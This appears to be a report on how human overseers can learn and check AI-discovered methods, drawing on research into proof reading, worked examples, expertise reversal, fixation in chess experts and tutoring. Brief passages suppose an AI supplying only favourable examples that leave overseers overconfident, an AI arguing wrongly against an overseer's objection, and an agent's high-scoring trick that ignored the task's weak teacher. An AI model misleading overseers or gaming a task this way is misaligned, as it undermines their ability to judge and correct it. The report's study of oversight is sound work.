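According to Loughborough University's guide, self-explanation training teaches students to distinguish self-explanation from monitoring and paraphrasing. Suppose r is the smallest positive number. Half of r is also positive and is smaller than r, so r can't be the smallest. A reader who thinks "fine, I follow that" is only monitoring, and one who repeats that half of r is smaller than r is paraphrasing. A reader who reasons that halving works for any positive number, so no choice of r could be the smallest, is self-explaining.

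In the first experiment, Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 students to receive the training or read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. All the students then read a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, and commented aloud on each line. The trained students gave an average of 11.5 explanations, and the others gave 5.8. On a 28-point comprehension test, the trained students averaged 18.2 and the others 14.2 (d = 0.95). The result was similar after adjusting for time spent studying the proof. Third-year students scored higher than first-year students overall, but the benefit of the training did not clearly differ between years.

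The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students, who did not have to speak. The students who received the training moved their eyes between the lines more often than the other group and looked at each spot for longer, an average of 301 milliseconds compared with 276. They also scored higher, with 7.56 out of 10 compared with 5.56.

In the third study, 107 students in an ordinary lecture course spent 15 minutes on either the training booklet or a booklet about time management. The benefit of training was smaller here, at d = 0.41 on a proof they read immediately afterwards and d = 0.35 on a different proof they read 20 days later. The trained students had therefore kept a way of reading and used it on new material, although both proofs were of a kind they could be expected to handle.

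Giving readers the missing explanations directly might work better. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) tested this in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, using e-Proofs, which show a proof on screen with arrows, boxes and a recorded commentary for each part. Alcock had designed them for a lecture course. Students liked them, rating them 25.5 out of 32 on average in a survey of 38 students.

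In the first study, 21 students spent 15 minutes on an e-Proof of a calculus theorem, and 28 others read the same proof on paper. The groups scored similarly on an immediate test. When they retook the test two weeks later, the e-Proof group scored 2.8 points lower out of 18, and the paper group 1.3 points lower. Averaged over both tests, the groups scored almost the same, so the e-Proof group must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind. The immediate test alone would not have shown that students given the e-Proof's commentary forgot more than those who read plain text.

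A second study, which tracked 34 students' eye movements, suggests why. Students looked at each spot for about 300 milliseconds when they read a plain proof or listened to the commentary, but for 287 milliseconds when they read an e-Proof with the commentary switched off. Roy and colleagues think students who knew an explanation was available relied less on their own thinking. They acknowledge that a different commentary, or one that made students answer questions, might work better.

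Reorganising a proof also has mixed results. Hodds and colleagues describe an experiment with structured proofs, which give the main idea first and the details later. Readers summarised the main idea better but did slightly worse on everything else, although the second difference could be due to chance. Another approach is to work through a proof using one typical number instead of a general symbol. Some trainee teachers saw the general argument in the example, but others did not, and some generalised too readily.

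Experts may gain less from the training than students did. In an earlier eye-movement study, mathematicians moved between the lines of a proof more than undergraduates did, so they probably already do much of what the training teaches. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) had experts and novices read proofs either to check them or to understand them, and found that the purpose made almost no difference to how people read. A mathematician checking an AI's proof may therefore be trying to understand it anyway.

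Self-explanation also depends on prior knowledge. Hodds and colleagues chose a proof that required only prime numbers, divisibility and ordinary algebra, so that every participant would have the necessary background. The training helped students use knowledge they already had. It can't supply a schema for an AI's new concept, and a reader who lacks one may invent a wrong reason for a step. The trained students did not give significantly fewer false explanations than the others. A student can check an explanation with a teacher, but a mistake about material that nobody else understands can last much longer.

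### Four lessons on an AI's method

Suppose an AI system finds a way to train a strong model from a weak teacher's unreliable answers to yes-or-no questions. The strong model first guesses the answer to each question, then trains only on the teacher's answers that match its guesses. This example is invented, but it resembles a much more complex method from Anthropic's experiment. That method also relied on the strong model's guesses before training, and it failed on code.

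If the teacher is right with probability p, the strong model's guess is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

share of kept answers that are right = pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The formula is short, but an overseer who only memorises it will misuse it. Four cases of 1,000 questions each could teach the idea behind it.

| Case | Teacher right | Guess right | Both right | Both wrong | Kept answers that are right |
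|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 70% | 80% | 560 | 60 | 560 of 620 (90%) |
| Contrasting | 70% | 50% | 350 | 150 | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Partly solved | 70% | 80% | 650 | 150 | 650 of 800 (81%) |
| New | 75% | 75% | 750 | 250 | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

The solved case uses mathematics questions and shows every step. The method keeps the 620 answers on which the teacher and the model agree, of which 560 are right and 60 are wrong. That makes 90% of the kept answers right, compared with 70% of the teacher's answers overall. Before going on, the overseer should explain that agreement helps because two sources with unrelated mistakes seldom make the same one.

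In the contrasting case, the method fails. The questions and the teacher are the same, but the strong model's guesses are no better than chance, so the method throws away half the answers and the rest are no more accurate than before. Because only the quality of the guesses has changed, the overseer can see what caused the failure. If the failing case had also used code instead of mathematics, the overseer might have blamed the subject. Another example in which the method works on code would help prevent this, for the same reason that Quilici and Mayer's students needed to see the same stories with different methods.

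The partly solved case returns to a teacher who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time. This time both learned from the same flawed source, so they share many mistakes. The lesson gives the number of questions both get right and the number both get wrong. The overseer has to work out what share of the kept answers are right and explain why it is 81% rather than 90%. The 150 wrong answers that are kept are mistakes the strong model already makes, so training on them would reinforce those mistakes.

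The writer has to choose carefully which step to leave out. Renkl reports that students learning how to find proofs learned less about proving when they had to fill gaps in the geometry. Here the important step to leave out is the question about shared mistakes, and the lesson could do the arithmetic for the overseer.

The new case comes without a solution. The teacher and the model compare pairs of summaries, and each always prefers the longer one, which is better in 750 of 1,000 pairs. They therefore agree on every pair, so the method removes nothing and 75% of the kept answers are right. An overseer who puts 75% into the formula twice will wrongly predict 90%. Predicting the correct share requires understanding that agreement is useful only when mistakes are unrelated, which is what the lessons were meant to teach.

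The wrong prediction would also make a good worked example with a mistake in it. The overseer would see the finished calculation of 90% and have to find the mistake. The arithmetic is correct, and the mistake is an unstated assumption. Beginners in the programming study usually missed this kind of error, so the example belongs after the other lessons.

### Who chooses the examples?

Examples can convey an idea that has no name yet. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles learned from positions and moves, although nobody had told them what the concepts were. In the lessons above, an overseer could likewise learn to distrust agreement between similar systems before anyone had a term for the problem. This is an advantage with AI-discovered knowledge, and it applies to experts as well as students.

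But whoever wrote the second half of those lessons had to know that shared mistakes matter. An AI system asked to illustrate its method could supply ten examples like the first case, all of them correct, and leave the overseer far too confident in the method. Asking the system for cases where the method fails is a sensible precaution. Overseers could also construct their own by changing one condition at a time and rerunning the method, if doing so is safe and doesn't take much time or money.

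The solutions in worked examples must also be correct. A chess program can supply strong moves, and Lean can confirm a proof. In the lessons, the column that shows where both are wrong comes from comparing their answers with an answer key. Researchers have such keys for the small problems they use to test training methods. For questions that no human can answer, they would have to teach with easier questions and hope that the overseer recognises the same fault in harder ones. Sweller and Cooper's students failed to show this kind of transfer.

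Experts sometimes learn from one another's finished work. Atkinson and colleagues note that people who already perform at a high level may study other experts to refine their technique. But most of the measured benefit of worked examples comes early in learning a skill, and it shrinks as knowledge grows. An overseer may be new to the AI's idea but expert in everything around it, so a lesson that explains every step could waste most of their time.

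## How does what an expert already knows change the teaching?

People who already know a topic sometimes learn less from a lesson that explains every step than from working alone, even though the same lesson helps beginners. Researchers call this expertise reversal. An overseer who studies an AI's discovery usually knows a lot about the field and nothing about the discovery, so the same person may need step-by-step explanation of the new material and independent work on the familiar material. Existing knowledge can also get in the way when a familiar idea comes to mind first and keeps the expert from noticing a better one.

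### When help starts to hurt

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews experiments that Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published between 1998 and 2001. The experiments followed trainees from their first lesson on a narrow task until they were fairly skilled at it. In one, 17 people learned to write switching equations, which describe when a circuit of relays (electrically operated switches) is on. One group studied worked examples, while the other explored by designing circuits on a screen and then writing equations for them. At first the examples group did better by 0.69 standard deviations. After both groups trained intensively, the exploring group did better by 0.33 standard deviations.

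Each group had only eight or nine people, so both figures have a margin of error of almost one standard deviation. The case for expertise reversal therefore rests on the pattern across many experiments. The table covers the whole series, and a positive number in it means the lesson with more help worked better.

| More help compared with less help | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
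| Worked examples or exploration (switching equations) | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worked examples or problems (programs for relay circuits) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problems (switching equations) | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Wiring diagram with or without text (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagram with or without narration | 1.18 | −0.62 |

The wiring diagrams give the clearest reversal. Beginners needed the text to understand the diagram, but after training they did better without it and found the diagram alone easier to study. Neither comparison of worked examples with ordinary problems shows a reversal. In one, the examples' advantage shrank. In the other, the trainees already knew something about the circuits, and practice on problems was at least as good as studying examples from the start.

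Kalyuga argues that guidance substitutes for knowledge the learner lacks. Without it, a beginner has to search by trial and error. But someone who already has a method must read the guidance and reconcile it with that method, which uses up working memory. The Shakespeare specialists had the same difficulty when they couldn't help checking a modern translation against their own reading.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, summarized in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, covered 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more from lessons with a lot of support than from lessons with little (d = 0.505), while learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned less (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average knowledgeable learner given a lot of support scored below about two thirds of similar learners given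 little. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

### Who counted as an expert?

Few of the people this research calls experts would be considered experts elsewhere. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) used a 12-question test to divide 185 students in an introductory engineering course into groups with low and high prior knowledge. One question asked what an electrical current is. In another study, researchers treated primary-school pupils as relative experts two weeks after the pupils had learned to read a bus timetable. Kalyuga notes that, by this narrow definition, even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

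These studies offer little evidence about professionals, but they show that modest knowledge of one task can change which lesson works best. Seniority in the wider field doesn't guarantee that knowledge. A number theorist with 30 years' experience has no schema for the way Claude chained theta lifts together, and is therefore a beginner on that part of the proof.

The harm from unnecessary help may also be smaller for professionals than for students. Reisslein and colleagues' software showed one step at a time and did not let students return to earlier problems, whereas a researcher with a written report can skip whatever looks familiar. But skipping is safe only if the reader can tell which parts are actually familiar, because a paragraph about a standard method may contain the one important change.

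### Full guidance on the idea, none on the field

If the effect depends on knowledge of the task at hand, a senior researcher may need every step of the new idea explained but no introduction to the field. Yeung and colleagues compared two ways of defining difficult words in a text, directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words (d = 0.30), while university students did better with the glossary (d = −0.53). A single document for an overseer could therefore define the AI's new terms where they occur and leave the field's standard terms to a glossary.

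People who know more about a subject can still need help with its harder material. Lee and colleagues taught middle-school pupils about gases with a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume either as words and numbers or with added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the lesson dealt with two of these quantities at a time, the pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When all three varied together, the pictures helped both groups. AI discoveries are likely to be difficult too, so an overseer who knows some of the concepts involved may still benefit from guidance on how they combine.

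Help can also come too early. In Seufert's study of learning from text and pictures, the students who knew the least could not use the help they were given because they lacked the basic concepts it relied on. The compliance officer from the beginning of this report might likewise need some background on a new training method before even a good worked example made sense.

The same goes for tools. Clarke and colleagues taught mathematics with spreadsheets to 20 students. Those new to spreadsheets learned more mathematics if they learned the software first (d = 1.47), while those who already knew spreadsheets did slightly better learning both together (d = −0.30). With so few students, the effect sizes are very uncertain, but it is sensible for an overseer who has never read Lean to learn it on familiar mathematics before using it to study a new proof.

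### A quick test of what someone knows

You can't tell from a job title which parts of an explanation a person needs. You could find out with a long examination, but few overseers would sit one before every report. Kalyuga and Sweller developed a much faster test, in which learners see a problem briefly and write down only their first step towards the solution. Given the equation 4(x + 2) = 20, a beginner might multiply out the bracket, someone with more practice might write x + 2 = 5, and someone fluent might write x = 3. People who can correctly skip more steps are likely to have more organised knowledge.

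In studies of algebra, coordinate geometry and arithmetic word problems, scores on this test correlated with scores on conventional tests at up to 0.92, and it took as little as a fifth of the time. In a variant, learners see possible steps and quickly judge whether each one is correct. Scores on the variant correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with researchers' observations of the same students solving problems aloud. The variant suits work that can be done correctly in more than one way, which includes most of what overseers do.

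The invented training method from the previous section, which keeps only the teacher's answers that match the strong model's guesses, can illustrate such a test for an overseer. A question about the field could be whether overfitting might explain why a model scores well on its training data and badly on new data. A question about the new idea could be whether, when a teacher and a model have learned from the same flawed source, multiplying their accuracies gives the share of questions both get right. An overseer could easily answer the first and miss the second, which requires noticing that the multiplication is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated.

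Speed is a less reliable sign of learning here than in algebra. Someone who jumps straight to the formula may have learned the idea, or may be applying an old habit to a case where it fails. The test should include cases where the familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. It should also ask several questions on each part, because someone guessing will get one yes-or-no question right half the time but four in a row only one time in 16.

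### When to take the help away

Kalyuga used quick tests to control an online tutorial on motion problems. Students moved on to harder problems only if they correctly judged every step before the final number and rated the task below 5 on a nine-point difficulty scale. The rating matters because someone who gets the right answer with great difficulty may still be working it out piece by piece.

The same rule could work for overseers if each part of the explanation has its own test.

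| Field around the idea | The new idea | What to give next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | The missing background, taught separately |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Complete worked examples of the idea and no review of the field |
| Right answers | Right answers, with effort | Partly solved cases |
| Right answers | Right answers, with ease | A new case with no solution |

An overseer who then fails a case should get back the help that the last step removed. A borderline result is harder. Let p be the chance that the person is still a beginner on this part. If the averages from the 2025 meta-analysis apply, help is worth giving when

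0.505p > 0.428(1 − p), or p > 0.46.

These averages come from students, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with a point The eLearning Coach draws from the same meta-analysis, that giving help to novices has a stronger effect than withholding it from experts. The threshold should probably be even lower for an overseer, because too little guidance can lead them to approve a faulty method, while unnecessary guidance takes some time and attention.

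Experiments support adjusting lessons this way. In an algebra tutorial that used the first-step test to set the level of guidance, students gained more than those whose lessons were not based on their own results (d = 0.46). A second version that also considered students' effort had an effect of 0.55. Both studies involved high-school students and a procedure with known steps.

Overseers could also choose how much help to take. In training for air traffic control, letting learners choose their own tasks worked as well as having a computer choose, and both worked better than a fixed sequence. But Kalyuga's review finds that research on learner control is inconclusive and more often negative, and that the people who choose well are mostly those who already know the subject. An overseer learning a new idea may therefore choose badly on the part where they need the most help, and a quick test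 would be a better guide than their confidence.

### Should an overseer try the problem first?

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, argues that students should try to solve a problem before a teacher explains it, an approach he calls productive failure. In one of his best-known tasks, students who have never heard of standard deviation get several years of scoring records for a few football players and have to invent a measure of who is most consistent. Most fail to come up with standard deviation. A teacher then compares their attempts with it and shows what each one misses. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies and found that students learned more when they tried problems before instruction rather than after it. The average advantage was about 0.36 standard deviations, and it was larger when lessons followed Kapur's design closely.

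In an experiment by Reisslein and colleagues, the better order for examples and problems depended on what students already knew. The students worked on calculating the total resistance of circuits. One group saw an example and then solved a matching problem, another solved the problem first, and a third got examples with more and more steps missing. The three groups did equally well overall, but students with little prior knowledge did better when the example came first (d = 0.33), and those with more knowledge did better when the problem came first (d = 0.37).

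The two results are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends on whether learners know enough to make a meaningful attempt. Students who want to measure consistency can try averages, ranges or graphs, and learn something from each attempt about what a good measure must do. The engineering students had to carry out a three-step calculation, with one try at each step before the software revealed the answer. Someone who didn't know the procedure had little to try and could learn little from a wrong answer.

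A researcher who knows the field but is new to an AI's idea should be able to make good attempts at solving the problem themselves. An overseer could spend 20 minutes designing a way to train a strong model from a weak teacher's answers before reading how the agreement method works. The attempt would clarify the problem, and comparing it with the AI's method would show exactly where the two differ. The overseer may, however, become attached to the first solution that comes to mind. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with experts and AI-discovered material.

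### When the first idea hides a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. Over 80% then kept using that method on problems that also had a much simpler solution. When he gave them a problem that only the simpler method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that hadn't done the first five puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

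Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), tested strong chess players. In their main position, White can win in five moves with a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A less familiar checkmate takes only three moves. The players had to find the shortest win. All of them quickly saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter.

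Those who didn't find it saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square, where it prevented the smothered mate. Now every one of them found the three-move win. Weaker players saw only this second version. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, summarise the results:

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one blocked |
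|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | | 0% |

When the familiar solution was on the board, each group of experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when it was absent. A player would almost never lose an ordinary game to someone that much weaker. But the familiar solution affected the strongest players least, and half the International Masters still found the better win.

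The eye-tracking study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*, shows that Candidate Masters who had found the smothered mate kept looking at the squares involved in it, even though they said, and believed, that they were searching for a shorter win. They spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the shorter win. A similar group saw only the version with the bishop moved. They looked at both sets of squares equally at first, then focused on the right ones shortly before announcing the solution. The familiar pattern had drawn the first group's attention to whatever fitted it.

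An overseer might likewise say, sincerely, that they had considered other explanations for an AI's result. Asking them to keep an open mind probably wouldn't help much, since the chess players were already trying to. Moving the bishop worked because it made the familiar answer impossible. A colleague could similarly ask the overseer to assume that the obvious explanation is false and find another that fits the same data.

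The bias is weaker when the familiar idea plainly fails, since expert players usually notice a blunder and look for another move. It is harder to overcome when the familiar idea works well enough that nothing prompts them to look further. Bilalić and colleagues point to a similar problem in medicine, where experts who find one abnormality in a chest X-ray tend to miss others. An overseer who finds one real flaw in an AI's proposal may likewise stop looking for more.

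Teaching a new idea can also create a new fixation. In an earlier chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, 10 of 12 players used a smothered mate and missed two shorter wins. Half the players then practised problems that used one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When they saw the original position again, they all found the win they had practised but still missed the other. Overseers who have just learned one of an AI's methods may likewise apply it to problems where a different method would work better.

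### Are experts set in their ways?

In 2010, the management scholar Erik Dane named the general worry "cognitive entrenchment", which he defined as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a field. He predicted that experts with very stable schemas would be quick and reliable at familiar work but slow to adapt when the problem changes. He also proposed that experts stay more flexible if their field keeps changing or if they regularly give attention to work outside it. His paper presents a theory but does not test it.

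Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg's experiment on the card game bridge, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, comes closer to a test. Experts and novices played against a computer after the researchers changed the rules. When the change affected the deep structure of the game, the experts had more trouble adapting than the novices but still played the changed game better.

Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, at which nobody is an expert, so the experiment can't show that experts are inflexible within their own field. This criticism is fair if the question is about chess masters playing chess. But the changed game may be the better comparison for overseers, because an AI's discovery can change which assumptions are safe while the field looks the same, as happened to complexity theorists when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted.

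Expertise may also make players more flexible. If it consists of a large store of chunks, a stronger player has more patterns to choose from and notices smaller differences between positions. That would explain why International Masters resisted the smothered mate better than Candidate Masters. The two accounts can both be right, because a large store of patterns helps when one of them fits the new situation, while long habit hurts when none does. The grandmasters who named AlphaZero's move and then played another may have been hindered by habit, since they had not learned how AlphaZero weighs material against space.

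### Teaching against a familiar belief

When a new idea contradicts what readers already believe, they may learn the correct explanation but go on using the old belief because it comes to mind first. A refutation text states the old belief, says that it is wrong, and explains what is true and why. For example, a science text might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, that this is false, and that the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. In 2022 Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera combined 44 comparisons and found that such texts improved learning by about 0.4 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that readers notice the conflict only if they have both ideas in mind at once.

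The same format would suit the AlphaZero puzzle in which a grandmaster rejected a pawn move because of Black's rook reply. A note could state that objection and then show what is wrong with the reply. An ordinary explanation of the pawn move might not mention the rook, so the grandmaster would still have the same reason to reject the move.

School textbook writers know the common misconceptions because teachers have seen them thousands of times. With a new AI discovery, nobody knows in advance which beliefs will get in the way. One way to find out would be to ask experts to predict results before they see them. If eight out of ten predict that the agreement method will reach 90% accuracy when the true figure is 75%, the explanation should begin by addressing that mistake.

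The expert's belief may also be the correct one. A science teacher who refutes a misconception about the seasons is right, but an AI system that argues against an overseer's objection may be wrong. Chess players can trust AlphaZero's judgement because it wins. But the researchers who rejected an agent's high-scoring trick that ignored the weak teacher were right to keep their own view of the problem. Overseers should therefore see a test of the disputed point, such as a case where the old belief and the new idea predict different results, before they read a text designed to change their minds.

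### Starting with the rule, then the exceptions

Sometimes the old belief is mostly right, and the hard part is learning when it fails. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, studied this with 207 people who learned to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. There were eight kinds of bug, which differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. One feature, such as the wings, was enough to sort six of the kinds correctly, but the other two were exceptions.

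Everyone saw 240 pictures with the same number of exceptions, but the order differed by group. One group saw exceptions mixed in evenly throughout. Another saw none in the first block of 48 pictures, then a rising share until exceptions made up half of the last block. A third group saw the reverse order. In a test without feedback, 65% of the people who started with no exceptions had learned both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw an even mixture and 19% of those who started with many exceptions.

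In the even mixture, someone who uses only the simple rule is right three times out of four and can easily dismiss the occasional mistake as bad luck. Rubruck and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, based on neural networks they trained on the same pictures in the same order. A network that learns the simple rule stops representing the features the rule doesn't need, which makes it hard to learn later that those features matter. When the share of exceptions grows, the network starts representing those features again.

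This predicts that the order matters most for learners who arrive with a strong simple rule, so a second experiment tested the prediction on 1,027 people. Half first practised on other bugs that they could sort by one feature, and half on bugs that required a combination of two. After the one-feature practice, starting with the simple rule raised the share who mastered the exceptions by the end of training from 42% to 79%. After the two-feature practice, the increase was smaller, from 51% to 73%. On the final test, too, the order made more difference to exceptions after the one-feature practice.

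The experiment has an obvious weakness as evidence about experts, because the belief people had to unlearn was only minutes old. The better order also ended with many exceptions, so the exceptions may have been fresher in people's minds at the test. Rubruck and colleagues checked this by giving their networks an extra block with an even mixture at the end. The better order's advantage on exceptions fell from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. They did not give people in the first experiment this block.

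If the finding holds for overseers, lessons on the agreement method should begin with several cases where agreement does make answers more reliable. Cases with shared mistakes would come next and gradually become common, even if they are rare in practice. A realistic sample might contain one such case in 50, and an overseer could review all 50 without reason to doubt the rule. Exceptions would make up half the cases in the last lesson and so seem far more common than they are, so the overseer would need to learn separately how often they occur.

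### Would a newcomer do better?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn observed that the people who overturn a scientific theory are almost always very young or very new to the field. If experts are attached to familiar ideas, it might seem better to give an AI's most surprising discoveries to people with less to unlearn.

The chess results suggest otherwise in most cases. A distracted International Master still found the short win more often than undistracted Class B and Class C players. Only the Class A players, who were well above average, did as well as the master. In the bridge experiment, the experts also kept their lead after the rules changed. A newcomer avoids the wrong first idea but may lack the knowledge to find the right one or to recognise it when an AI supplies it.

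People who know more before a lesson usually know more after it, but that doesn't show that they learned more from it. On average, prior knowledge predicts gains only weakly, and the relation ranges from strongly positive to strongly negative across studies. Expertise may speed up learning of what fits it and slow learning of what contradicts it, which would explain the variation. Most of an AI's discovery will probably fit what experts already know, as the weak-to-strong methods mostly did, and a newcomer would have to learn that part from scratch.

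Few parts are likely to contradict an expert's habits, but a decision may depend on them. A sensible arrangement would be for an experienced overseer to do most of the work and a competent colleague from a neighbouring field to examine the disputed step without first hearing the overseer's explanation. The colleague would be roughly like the Class A players, skilled enough to find the answer and not distracted by a familiar one.

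## How much does a tutor add, and can the AI be the tutor?

An overseer who needs full guidance on a new idea but none on the field around it would benefit from a private tutor, who can adjust the lesson minute by minute. In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that tutoring raises students' scores by two standard deviations (sigmas) compared with ordinary class teaching, enough to lift an average student above 98% of the class. Most later estimates are less than half that size, which is still large for education, where most programmes raise scores by 0.1 standard deviations or less.

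AI tutors now do nearly as well as human tutors on standard material. Whether an AI can tutor people on its own discovery is less certain, because the tutors in these studies taught material that other people had already mastered, with answers known independently of the tutor.

### Where the two sigmas came from

Bloom relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, who read both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, found the experiments small but well designed. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to different kinds of teaching for three weeks. The younger pupils learned probability and the older ones cartography, because both were new to them. On the final test, the tutored pupils outscored the ordinary classes by an average of two standard deviations.

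But the tutored pupils got more than a tutor. Everyone took a quiz after each unit. A tutored pupil who scored below 80% in Anania's study, or below 90% in Burke's, got help with the concepts they had missed and then took a second quiz with new questions. Pupils in the ordinary classes never had a second quiz. In Anania's study, tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three.

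Another group learned in a class but also had the extra feedback and quizzes, an approach called mastery learning. These pupils scored about 1.1 standard deviations above pupils in ordinary classes, so more than half of Bloom's effect appeared without a tutor. Von Hippel credits the other 0.9 to tutoring, which assumes that the extra quizzes help as much with a tutor as without one. Part of the 0.9 may also come from the tutors' training in asking leading questions and correcting mistakes. A passage quoted on the blog Isegoria describes the tutors as undergraduates studying education who prepared with the experimenter every day for a week.

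### Why other estimates are smaller

Anania and Burke tested pupils only on what they had just taught, and tests of this kind produce larger effects. In 1982 Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik reviewed 65 studies of tutoring. The average effect was 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by the studies' own researchers, but only 0.27 on broad standardized tests. A 2020 review by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan covered 96 studies, none of which found an effect of two standard deviations. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of human and computer tutors, mostly in science and mathematics, found a higher average effect.

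| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tutor, feedback and extra quizzes (Anania and Burke) | 2.0 |
| Feedback and extra quizzes in a class (Anania and Burke) | 1.1 |
| Tutoring, narrow tests (1982 review) | 0.84 |
| Human tutors (VanLehn's 2011 review) | 0.79 |
| Tutoring, all tests (2020 review) | 0.37 |
| Tutoring, standardized tests (1982 review) | 0.27 |

A narrow test is less of a flaw when an overseer has one new method to learn. We wouldn't expect a day spent on that method to improve the overseer's knowledge of machine learning in general, so the 0.84 from narrow tests may be a fairer guide than the 0.27 from broad ones. But if the test only repeats the lesson's cases, an overseer could score high and still approve the method for a case where it fails.

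The effects of tutoring also shrink as programmes grow. In 2024 Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken combined 265 randomized trials. Large American programmes that aimed to raise standardized test scores had an average effect a third to a half as large as the average across all the trials. Education Next describes an evaluation of paid tutoring in four large school districts, where pupils got about half an hour a week and usually shared a tutor. Pupils benefited only in Chicago, by 0.06 standard deviations. Teams of overseers are small enough to avoid this problem, but they may not find anyone who knows an AI's discovery well enough to tutor them.

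### Feedback on every step

In VanLehn's review, tutoring software that only marked the final answer raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations, while software that responded to each step of a student's work raised them by 0.76, almost as much as human tutors did.

Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and a student has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each one. The final answer will be wrong about 65% of the time, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. A student who learns only that the answer is wrong has to look for the mistake in all ten steps, but feedback at every step narrows the search to one.

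Feedback on each step would also help an overseer who wrongly predicts that the agreement method will be 90% accurate when the teacher and the model share all their mistakes. A text can give the correct figure, 75%, but the overseer then has to work out where the 90% came from. A tutor can stop the overseer at the step of multiplying 75% by 75% and ask how often the teacher and the model disagree. Since they never disagree, the overseer can see that multiplying was the mistake.

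VanLehn doubted that human tutors owe much of their success to diagnosing misconceptions or choosing what the learner works on next. He found that they rarely diagnose a student's misconceptions in detail and often follow a fixed order of topics. He gave more credit to feedback and to hints that keep students reasoning for themselves.

Choosing problems well can still help. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes an experiment in which all students had the same AI tutor, but only some got a personalized sequence of problems. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than the rest.

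Making learners master one topic before they move on has less reliable support than Bloom's figures suggest. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils who practised mathematics on a computer, some with AI help and some without. The rule led more pupils to get three answers right in a row, but by itself it did not improve their scores a week later. Pupils who had both the rule and AI help showed the most promising results, but their gain was only marginally significant and came mainly from material they had practised. A second attempt may be of little use unless the learner gets a good correction first.

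### Tutors who were not allowed to explain

In 2001, Michelene Chi and colleagues tested how much a tutor's explanations matter, with eighth graders learning about blood circulation from a text. In one study, the tutors taught however they liked. In another, they could not give explanations or feedback, only prompts such as asking what a sentence meant.

The pupils learned just as much from the tutors who only prompted them as from those who explained. Chi and colleagues think this was because the pupils did more of the reasoning themselves and read more of the text, although weak readers benefited less. The studies were too small to rule out a modest advantage for explaining. Their results are consistent with the experiments in which students understood proofs better after learning to explain each line to themselves.

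Chi's tutors knew the subject and could tell which sentences were worth asking about. The pupils also had a correct text, so they could look things up when the tutor would not explain. A tutor who only asks questions might not need to know the answers, which would be good news for overseers, but the study did not test this.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors based on GPT-4 in a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

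During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third group had a version that gave hints and avoided revealing the answer. The hint-giving version's instructions contained correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table shows the average score of the classes without a chatbot. The score for each chatbot is that average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

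| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

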